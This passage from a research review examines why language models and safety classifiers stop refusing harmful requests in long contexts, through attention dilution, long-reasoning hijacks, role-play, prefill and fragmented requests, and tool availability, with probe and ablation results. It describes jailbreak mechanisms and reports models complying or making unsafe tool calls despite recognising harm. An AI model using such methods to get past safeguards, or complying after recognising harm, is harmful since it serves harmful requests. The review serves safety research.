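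Their full contribution could be larger, because the boost acted only at the final token. Information from the unsafe text can also reach that token indirectly, through the tokens in between. If dilution weakens those earlier steps too, a boost at the final token would not repair them.

Another method from the same study sharpens the selected heads at every position, exaggerating the differences between their attention scores, so it can be used without knowing where the unsafe text is. On 960 attack prompts that place harmful instructions inside harmless text, it raised average recall from 65.0 to 75.2 per cent. This is a bigger gain than boosting produced, but the comparison is not fair because the researchers chose the number of heads and the amount of sharpening separately for each range of lengths. Their system also kept every unsafe verdict from the unmodified classifier, so recall could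 not fall. On their main test, false alarms rose as well, from 16.9 to 21.9 per cent.

Splitting the input into short pieces and checking each one worked better still, with a recall of 81.3 per cent on the same attack prompts. This reverses dilution, because the unsafe text makes up a larger share of its piece than of the whole input. But each harmless piece is another chance for a false alarm, and the false alarm rate on the main test reached 29.4 per cent.

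### Do classifiers tell us about chat models?

There is some reason to expect chat models to lose track of harmful text in a similar way, since developers usually make classifiers by further training an existing language model. Chen, Wu and Hu compared the six classifiers with the models they came from and found that mostly the same heads attended to unsafe text, with rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.96 at the longest length. Training had mostly strengthened these heads. At 32,768 words, the leading heads gave unsafe text 3.2 to 14.7 per cent of their attention in the classifiers and 1.7 to 5.7 per cent in the original models. The original models may therefore lose track of unsafe text more easily, although the comparison measured only attention, not whether the models recognised harm or refused.

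Chat models get worse at locating harmful text when there is more harmless text around it. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, gave Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B numbered lists of sentences, mostly social media posts and Wikipedia comments, and asked which were harmful. When the researchers kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, recall fell, but the proportion of sentences the models flagged stayed close to the true proportion. The models could apparently estimate how much of the text was harmful without identifying the right sentences.

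It is unclear what this means for refusal. Detecting that some of the text is harmful might be enough to make a model refuse, even if it cannot locate the harm. But an accurate estimate of the harmful share would still be very low if only one sentence among hundreds were harmful. The study also had no comparison task, such as finding the sentences about food, so part of the decline may reflect the difficulty of picking numbers from a long list.

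Dilution can also happen when a probe reads a signal that is still present in the model. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that probes trained on short inputs failed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in long ones. A simple probe scores every token and averages the scores. Suppose 100 harmful tokens each score 5 and every other token scores −1. With 100 other tokens, the average is 2. With 9,900 others, it falls to −0.94, even though the harmful tokens' scores haven't changed. Using the highest score instead of the average avoids this, and probes based on that idea worked better on long inputs.

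Attention heads also compute weighted averages, so a chat model could lose a signal in much the same way. The information would still exist at the request's tokens, but too little of it would reach the position where the answer begins.

This explanation is hard to apply to chat models, mainly because a model has to read a harmful request to carry it out. A classifier that misses an unsafe text can still answer "safe", but a chat model that missed the request would give an irrelevant answer, which most studies would not count as harmful. Dilution can therefore explain compliance only if it weakens the request's signal too much for the heads that detect harm, but not for the heads the model uses to answer it. This is possible, since Chu and colleagues found particular heads that respond to harmful words, but the classifier experiments do not test it.

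The harmful text is also placed differently, since most attacks on chat models put the request close to the end of the prompt, while the classifiers had to find unsafe text at various points. Most of the newer chat models that Fu and colleagues tested responded safely to explicit requests placed inside 64,000 tokens of other text, whereas most of the classifiers failed at much shorter lengths.

Classifiers sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to dilution. In many-shot jailbreaking prompts, the demonstrations disrupted the usual output format of one classifier, YuFeng-XGuard, so 88.1 per cent of its outputs were not valid verdicts.

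### Refusal after long reasoning

The most direct evidence on chat models comes from reasoning models, which can write thousands of tokens between the request and the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied attacks that make a model reason at length about a harmless puzzle before it responds to a harmful request. They propose that the long reasoning weakens the refusal signal, an effect they call refusal dilution.

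Their attack succeeded on 94 to 100 per cent of 100 harmful requests against Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini, Grok 3 Mini and Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures do not isolate the effect of length, because the attack also changes how the request appears in the prompt.

A pilot experiment on the open model s1-32B varied the reasoning more directly. The model complied with 27 of 100 harmful requests when the researchers replaced its reasoning with a short placeholder, 51 when it reasoned as usual, and 80 when the prompt told it to reason for longer. The trend is large, but the three conditions differ in more than length. Removing the reasoning skips a step the model was trained to take, and the instruction to reason for longer could itself encourage the model to answer.

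GPT-5-mini showed no clear trend as its reasoning effort increased. The attack succeeded 72 per cent of the time at minimal effort, 76 per cent at low effort and 68 per cent at high effort. These rates are 36, 38 and 34 successes out of 50 requests, so the differences could easily be chance. The effort setting also does not fix how long the reasoning will be. The result is therefore only weak evidence against refusal dilution, but it does not support the idea that more reasoning effort makes this model safer.

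### The refusal component during reasoning

Zhao and colleagues looked for the cause in Qwen3-14B. They first found a refusal direction using the method of Arditi and colleagues. Removing it raised the rate of harmful answers from 11 to 91 per cent, and adding it lowered the share of harmless requests the model answered from 94 to 1 per cent. The direction therefore strongly affects refusal in this reasoning model, at least with short prompts.

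They then measured the refusal component after about 1,000, 3,000, 11,000, 21,000, 31,000 and 47,000 tokens. To get these lengths, they had the model write a full solution to a puzzle and then deleted text from the middle, so each version kept the same prompt and the same beginning and end of the reasoning. They did this for harmless requests, plainly harmful requests, and harmful requests inside a simple jailbreak prompt.

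In both harmful conditions, the refusal component fell as the reasoning got longer, most strongly in the late layers. It stayed comparatively stable for harmless requests, so long reasoning probably doesn't just shift every state along the refusal direction. The decline was weaker in GPT-OSS-20B, but memory limits restricted that test to between 1,000 and 8,000 tokens.

This is stronger evidence than the success rates, because the request and the puzzle stayed the same while the length changed. But the paper's procedure measures the refusal component at the last token of the puzzle solution, before the model reasons about the harmful request. A low value there may only mean that the model is still processing the puzzle, and the signal could recover when it turns to the request.

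The experiment also does not separate the effect of length from that of content, because the added text was always harmless puzzle-solving. Equally long reasoning about the request itself might keep the refusal component high, or even raise it.

### Why a falling attention ratio is not dilution

To find out why the component fell, Zhao and colleagues compared two parts of the prompt:

attention ratio = attention to the harmful request ÷ attention to the puzzle

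As Qwen3-14B's reasoning grew from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, the average ratio fell by about 17 per cent, from 0.190 to 0.158. The researchers interpret this as evidence that reasoning dilutes attention to the harmful request.

Uniform dilution, however, would leave the ratio unchanged. Suppose a head gives 2 per cent of its attention to the request and 10 per cent to the puzzle, a ratio of 0.2. If additional reasoning halves both shares, they become 1 and 5 per cent, and the ratio is still 0.2. A falling ratio means that the request loses attention proportionally faster than the puzzle does. That could happen simply because the model keeps attending to the puzzle's details while solving it.

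Attention to the request may also have fallen in absolute terms, as the dilution formula would predict, but the ratio cannot show this. The researchers also mapped attention in ten successful attacks. When the model began its harmful answer, most of its attention was on the reasoning and little on the request. These maps cover the relevant moment, but there are no matching maps for short reasoning or for refusals.

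Another limitation is that the attention measurements stop at 4,000 tokens, while most of the refusal measurements come from reasoning of 11,000 tokens or more. The 17 per cent decline may continue, level off or reverse beyond 4,000 tokens.

### Removing heads

Zhao and colleagues next selected heads between layers 15 and 35 in which the attention ratio fell most consistently as the reasoning grew. Removing these heads lowered the refusal component more than removing the same number of random heads did. Heads from layers 15 to 23 had a larger effect than those from later layers. Zhao and colleagues report selecting 60 heads, but their plots show the effect of removing only six at a time.

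The researchers conclude that their attack works by undermining these heads. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that the refusal component depends partly on what the heads write to the residual stream. Removing a head deletes everything it contributes, whereas a fall in its attention to the request changes only part of what it reads. The heads might also contribute to refusal by reading something other than the request. The researchers measured the refusal component and did not report whether the model refused less often.

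Redirecting an attention head's focus can affect refusal much more than removing the head. Srivastava and Panda (2026), in *Attention Is Where You Attack*, found that removing heads that attend to system instructions barely changed refusal, but redirecting the attention of such heads often defeated it.

A restoration test would be stronger. In a case where the model complied after long reasoning, the researchers would raise the selected heads' attention to the request to the level seen after short reasoning, and no higher, then check whether the model refused.

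### Attempts to restore attention

*Attention Slipping* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2025) comes closest to this test in chat models, though it does not cover long reasoning. It compares the attention a harmful request receives inside an attack prompt with the attention it receives alone, in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. A ratio of 1 means the two amounts are equal.

In one attack, software optimised 60 tokens placed after the request. Optimising them lowered the median ratio in Gemma from about 0.8 to about 0.3. The number of added tokens stayed the same, so their content must have caused the fall.

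The researchers also tested prompts with eight harmful demonstrations, replacing different proportions of them with the placeholder "x". As more of the original text remained, attention to the request fell and attack success rose. The placeholders were meant to remove the text's meaning while keeping the surrounding text in place, so the decline in attention also seems to depend more on content than on length. Demonstrations may draw attention because they resemble the request or establish a pattern for the answer. Memory limits prevented the team from using more than eight demonstrations, whereas other many-shot experiments use hundreds.

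They then tried to reverse the loss by sharpening attention throughout the model. Their method divides the attention scores by a number *T* below 1 before applying softmax, while keeping the total attention on the prompt the same. On prompts that had bypassed the models' safeguards, the average attack success rate fell from 100 to 51 per cent. It fell to 28 per cent in Gemma but only to 75 per cent in Mistral. The quality of ordinary answers declined slightly, with the average win rate against a reference model falling from 83.2 to 80.7 per cent.

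Sharpening shifts attention toward the tokens that already have the most, so it does not necessarily restore attention to the request. Suppose three tokens have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the last belongs to the request. With *T* at 0.5, softmax in effect squares the weights and rescales them to about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, so the request loses almost half of its attention.

Hu and colleagues suggest that sharpening may stop an attack either by returning attention to the request, so that the model refuses, or by moving even more attention away from it, so that the model no longer understands what to answer. Both outcomes lower the attack success rate, but only the first supports the idea that the model complied because it lost attention to the request. They do not report how many failed attacks ended in refusals and how many in irrelevant answers.

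Chen, Wu and Hu avoided some of this ambiguity by sharpening only the attention heads that already attended more to unsafe text than to the text around it. But they measured a classifier's output, so their result doesn't show whether a chat model would refuse.

Restoring attention only at the final token might also fail to bring back refusal even if lost attention is the cause. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) replaced internal states in small Qwen and Llama models with states that lead to refusal. Replacing the states of only a few tokens just after the harmful concept produced refusal rates above 60 per cent at best, compared with about 30 per cent at the final token. Refusal seems to begin forming while the model is still reading the request. Because attention is causal, text added after that point can affect only how much of the signal later tokens pick up.

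*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) examined a failure that does not depend on long context. In these attacks, the attacker supplies the opening words of the model's answer, which reduced refusals of harmful requests to at most 7 per cent. Adding a direction for harm over the first half of the answer raised the refusal rate to 42 per cent, about the same as adding it throughout. When the direction was added only in the second half, the rate reached only 6 per cent, even at double strength. As a control, the researchers added random directions of equal size, which produced between a third and a half of the same recovery, so that share of the effect cannot be credited to the harm signal.

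## Does the model still recognise harm when it complies?

A model that complies with a harmful request may have missed the harm, or it may have recognised the harm and answered anyway. If surrounding text dilutes the request, the model should recognise harm less well, because less information about the request reaches the parts of the model that detect harm. If a change of character blocks refusal, the model should still recognise the harm.

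The result depends on where researchers measure recognition. Later text cannot change the states at the request's own tokens, so a probe there would find recognition intact however much reasoning or filler followed. The two explanations differ most at the position where the answer begins, because dilution could keep the information from reaching it. The harm signal there should be weak if dilution is the cause, and strong if refusal is blocked.

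### Separate directions for harm and refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, asked whether models understand harm or have only learned to refuse. They recorded the model's internal states at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which ends with the template's closing tokens. At each position, they found the typical state for harmful requests that the model refused and the typical state for harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which of the two the model's internal state resembled when it made a mistake.

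For harmful requests that the model wrongly answered, its internal state at the last instruction token still resembled its state for other harmful requests. By the end of the prompt, it resembled the state for requests the model had answered. For harmless requests that the model wrongly refused, the state resembled that of other harmless requests at the last instruction token and that of refused requests at the end of the prompt. The model therefore seems to judge harm first, then decide whether to refuse over the prompt's remaining tokens.

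Zhao, Huang and colleagues derived a harmfulness direction from the first position. Steering along it made Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 refuse harmless requests, but so did steering along the refusal direction. To tell the two directions apart, the team added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer for harmless requests from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

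The first result is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement, since a simple push towards refusal should not produce "Certainly". The second is weaker evidence because "No", the correct answer for a harmless request, is also a word the refusal direction may favour. An unchanged "No" therefore does not show that the judgement stayed the same. In the online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" is not a refusal. One of the researchers replied that the refusal direction may promote the words models use to refuse, without representing a decision to decline.

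Some jailbreak prompts suppressed the refusal signal, but the harmfulness signal stayed high. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests also left the harmfulness signal largely unchanged. On Qwen2, a detector based on this signal identified 75 per cent of harmful prompts that used persuasion, while Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier, identified 17.8 per cent.

### Different attacks suppress different signals

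*HARC* measured the harmfulness and refusal signals in Llama 3.1 8B under three attacks. Role-play suppressed only the refusal signal, rewriting the request suppressed only the harmfulness signal, and disguising the request as code suppressed both. The model complied with rewritten requests even though the refusal signal was still active, so that signal alone is not a reliable measure of whether the model will refuse.

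Once the model began to answer, the harmfulness signal returned strongly under the first two attacks and moderately under the third. This may simply be a response to the harmful text the model had just written, because the researchers found the direction for this stage by contrasting harmful answers with harmless ones.

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, followed the signal from the request to the start of the answer. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, and subtracted the average state for the harmless requests from the average for the harmful ones. They did this with and without role-play text around the request, and calculated

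score = (**δ** · **r**) ÷ ‖**r**‖²

where **r** is the difference without role-play and **δ** is the difference with it. A score of 1 means that the original difference survived in full, and 0 means that none of it survived along the original direction.

When role-play stopped three models from refusing, the score in the late layers was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the start of the answer. When the models refused despite the role-play, the score at the start of the answer was 0.26 to 0.30.

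It looks as if the change of character blocks refusal, but dilution would also produce a strong signal at the request and a weak one at the answer. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that they found a pattern across positions but did not identify how the signal is lost. The character may also matter less than the term "role-play" suggests. Adding the character description to prompts that already contained the scenario and instructions raised harmful compliance by only 12.4 percentage points on average.

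Adding the missing difference back where the answer begins restored refusal in up to 100 per cent of cases, but the team used the same requests to find the difference and to test it. A related edit, which the team tested on new requests, did not restore safety selectively, because it also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* studied attacks that supply the opening words of the answer. Prompts that the model answered still scored between 0.91 and 0.98 on a harm probe. The paper notes that the attack could not have changed these scores, because it adds text only after the point where the probe reads. A weaker version of the attack was more informative, because the model refused 41 of 70 requests and complied with 29. Higher harm scores predicted refusal moderately well, at 0.63 to 0.72 on an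 accuracy measure where 0.5 is chance. A stronger harm signal therefore seems to make refusal harder to override, although the sample was small.

### A sudden drop after reasoning

In reasoning models, researchers can follow the signal token by token from the request to the answer. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict refusal from the model's state at a text's final token, then applied it to every token of the prompt and the reasoning.

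In models with poor safety, including small Qwen and Llama models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the probe's score rose during the reasoning and levelled off about as high as in safer models. It then fell sharply over the few tokens that close the reasoning before the answer. Qwen3-Thinking and other safer models showed little or no drop.

Yin and colleagues conclude that the unsafe models recognise harm and intend to refuse until the end of their reasoning. But their probe cannot separate recognition from intention, because all its refusal examples came from harmful requests and its compliance examples from ordinary ones. The high score during reasoning may mean only that the model recognised harm. The probe may also be less reliable in the middle of the reasoning, since it was trained on final tokens. The drop is harder to dismiss, because the same closing tokens did not produce a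 drop for harmless requests.

The team traced the drop to a small number of attention heads that lowered the refusal score. Removing about 3 per cent of heads cut the attack success rate to below 10 per cent. The paper gives baselines for two models, in which the rate had been between 19 and 38 per cent. These heads apparently work against refusal, which fits blocked refusal better than simple dilution. Under simple dilution, heads would carry less information about the request, and removing them should not help.

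The attack success rate does not show how many safe answers were refusals, because Llama Guard 4, which judged the answers, could also count an incoherent answer as safe. The researchers warn that removing heads may damage other abilities, and they did not generate answers with 10 per cent of heads removed because the text might have become incoherent. Removing the same number of random heads would help show whether the effect was specific to the heads they chose.

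Cutting the reasoning short made the drop smaller and refusals more common. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* also found a weaker refusal signal after longer reasoning, but in that study the signal had already fallen by the end of a harmless puzzle, whereas here it stayed high until the reasoning ended. The subject of the reasoning may explain the difference, since a model reasoning about a harmful request keeps producing text about it.

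### Safety heads do different jobs in different models

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, looked for attention heads that affect whether a model refuses or continues a harmful text. They called a head a safety head if removing it made attacks more successful, and a continuation head if removing it made them less successful. In LLaMA-2 7B, multiplying the output of three safety heads by five reduced the attack success rate on one test set from 16.0 to 4.4 per cent. Doing the same to three continuation heads raised the rate to 64.2 per cent.

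To find out what the safety heads do, they reused the question about whether a request could cause harm. The table shows how often the models identified harmful requests as harmful.

| Model | Safety heads removed | Unchanged | Safety heads multiplied by five |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 51.5% | 89.0% | 96.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 97.1% | 97.1% | 44.6% |

The safety heads in LLaMA-2 help the model recognise harm. Removing those in Qwen2.5 didn't affect recognition, but strengthening them fivefold made the model worse at the task. Deng and colleagues conclude that the Qwen heads control refusal, and that strengthening them made the model refuse when it should have confirmed the harm. The removal result is better evidence that these heads don't serve recognition, because such a large increase could disrupt the model.

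The study finds that heads with a similar effect on attacks can do different jobs in different models. If a long context weakened these heads, LLaMA-2 might fail to recognise harm, while Qwen2.5 might recognise it and still comply. The study does not find separate sets of heads for recognition and refusal within the same model.

### When the model has to infer the harm

Splitting a harmful request into fragments adds another possible point of failure, because the model has to piece together the harmful aim before it can judge it. Fu and colleagues split requests in three ways. Averaged across the three methods and 15 models, 55 per cent of responses were safe with no added text, 43 per cent at 16,000 tokens and 42 per cent at 64,000.

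When the team split harmless requests in the same ways, GPT-OSS-20B identified the aim in 95 to 100 per cent of cases at every length. In the hardest version, it identified the aim every time, even at 64,000 tokens, where only 40 per cent of its responses to harmful requests were safe. Most of the failures therefore probably happened after the model had assembled the request, although its success with harmless requests does not prove that it assembled each harmful one.

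In the same test, when a harmless request appeared in full at a single point in 64,000 tokens, the model reconstructed it only 75 per cent of the time. Its 99 per cent safety score for explicit harmful requests may therefore include cases where it never found the request, which count as safe under the lenient scoring.

Fu and colleagues also read GPT-OSS-20B's written reasoning for 900 fragmented requests at 16,000 tokens. They separated cases where the model did not identify the harm from cases where it gave a warning but complied.

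| Reasoning effort | Safe | Harm not identified | Warned but complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| Medium | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
| High | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

The model failed to identify the harm in 78 per cent of its unsafe responses at low reasoning effort and 57 per cent at high effort. More reasoning mainly helped it notice harm, but the model still gave some unsafe responses after noticing. This is the opposite of the pattern in the previous reasoning studies, perhaps because the model needs to reason before it can recognise these requests as harmful.

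The classification relies on what the model wrote, so it may miss harm that the model represents internally but doesn't mention. It also covers only one context length, so it doesn't show whether adding text weakens recognition of harm or the step from recognition to refusal. More reasoning did help at the longest length, 64,000 tokens, where high effort raised GPT-OSS-120B's average safety score from 12 to 63 per cent.

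### How reliable are the signals?

Readings along a model's harmfulness direction can depend on features of the text that have little to do with harm. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that the instruction's last token explained these readings in 71 of 75 training runs. Comparing only prompts with the same last token still left a consistent signal. The readings may therefore reflect harm, but researchers need to control for how the prompt ends.

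A request's wording also affects how a harm probe scores it. The probe in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* scored harmful requests worded like its training examples 0.97 on average, and other unsafe requests 0.49. Training it on more varied examples raised its false-alarm rate from 12 to 64 per cent on harmless requests that sound dangerous. A low score in a long conversation could therefore mean that the model has not recognised the harm, or that the wording differs from the probe's training examples.

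The refusal component has a related problem, because models may have several refusal directions. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) derived 11 directions from different reasons for refusing, such as crime, missing information or a request the model cannot carry out. Most pairs of directions had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were close to zero.

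Adding almost any of the 11 directions made the models refuse nearly everything, harmful or not, though they gave different reasons. Removing the directions revealed larger differences. In Gemma 2 9B, removing any one direction stopped at most 14.1 per cent of refusals in a test that mixed the categories, while removing a direction derived from all the categories stopped 81.1 per cent. A refusal component measured along one direction could therefore fall while other refusal signals remained.

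*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* also supports this. In the Qwen models it tested, no single direction predicted the decision to refuse with a score above 0.73, and none controlled it. A probe that used the whole state scored about 0.85. A single direction did work in another small model, SmolLM2, so the number of directions involved in refusal may vary between models.

### Refusal signals when tools are available

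Agents are a useful test of these measurements because the same model may refuse a request in chat and carry it out with a tool. For *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,304 prompts covering finance, healthcare, education and law. Under ordinary instructions, five models made unsafe tool calls for 10 to 52 per cent of the harmful requests they had refused in chat.

The refusal component fell in four of the five models when tools were available, and lower values predicted unsafe calls in all five. The team then removed the refusal direction in chat to see whether refusal depended on it, and restored the component to its chat value in prompts with tools.

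| Model | Component with tools | Chat refusals before / after removing the direction | Unsafe calls prevented by restoring the component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | Fell | 78 / 94% | 24% |
| Mistral 7B | Fell | 49 / 33% | 20% |
| Command R 7B | Fell | 68 / 33% | 34% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Fell | 66 / 100% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No clear change | 71 / 59% | 13% |

Gupta and colleagues found that removing the supposed refusal direction made Qwen3 and Gemma 3 refuse more. This may be consistent with the work of Arditi and colleagues, who chose the direction whose removal best stopped refusal. Gupta and colleagues chose the direction that most clearly separated harmful from harmless requests, which does not necessarily control refusal.

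The chosen directions also affected other behaviour. Arditi and colleagues had rejected directions whose removal changed a model's predictions on harmless prompts too much, and only the direction chosen for Command R passed that check. In Gemma 3, removing the original direction made the output unusable, so the 100 per cent figure comes from an adjusted version.

Restoring the component prevented most unsafe calls only in Gemma 3, almost always by stopping the model from calling any tool. In all five models, at least 80 per cent of the remaining calls were unsafe. The direction seems to have more effect on whether a model calls a tool than on how safe the call is.

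Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) found in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* that refusal rates in eight models fell by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points when the prompt made tools available and told the model to use them. Showing the model the tools while asking it to reply in words was enough to lower refusal in every model. The harmfulness of a request remained easy to read from the model's internal state, but a level of harm that led to refusal in chat often led to compliance with tools.

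This is some of the clearest evidence that a model can still recognise harm when it fails to refuse, especially because the team estimated directions separately for chat and for tools. However, in all seven models tested for this, the harm signal depended on partly different neurons in the two settings. Tool descriptions also make the prompt longer, and neither study separated the effect of the extra text from the effect of the tools.

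### Can a direction from short prompts measure a long context?

Researchers usually derive refusal directions from short prompts. For example, *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* used 450 harmful and 450 harmless requests, each a single message. A long context can distort measurements along these directions in at least two ways.

The refusal component can fall for harmful requests because of a shift that affects every request. Suppose it averages 4 for harmful requests and 1 for harmless ones in short prompts, and a long conversation lowers these averages to 2 and −1. The component for harmful requests has halved, but the gap is still 3, so the model may distinguish the two as well as before. Measuring harmless requests in the same context reveals such a shift. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* included this control.

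The other is rotation, where the signal keeps its strength but points in a new direction. If the old and new directions have a cosine similarity of 0.2, a signal of size 10 would measure 2 along the old direction. Comparing harmful requests with harmless ones does not reveal rotation, because it can shrink the measured gap between them even when the true gap has not changed. Researchers have found that directions for factuality and agreement can change during a conversation.

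To check for rotation, researchers would need to place harmful and harmless requests in the same long context and derive the direction again at each length. They could then compare it with the original and test whether removing it still stops refusal. Gupta and colleagues did the first part of this check for tools. The similarity between the directions from chat and from tool prompts was 0.74 to 0.80 in Qwen3, Mistral and Gemma 3, so the fall in those models was probably a real weakening along much the same direction. The similarity was only 0.39 in Command R, where rotation may account for part of the fall. It was 0.21 in Llama, so the lack of a clear change there is weak evidence about whether tools weakened refusal.

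Chowdhury and colleagues' measurements allow a similar check for role-play. In Gemma 2 9B, the difference between harmful and harmless requests at the start of the answer shrank to about 25 per cent of its original length, and to about 11 per cent when measured along its original direction. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a cosine similarity of roughly 0.46, so the difference had rotated as well as shrunk. Measuring only along the original direction would therefore overstate the loss of signal, putting it at 89 per cent instead of about 75 per cent.
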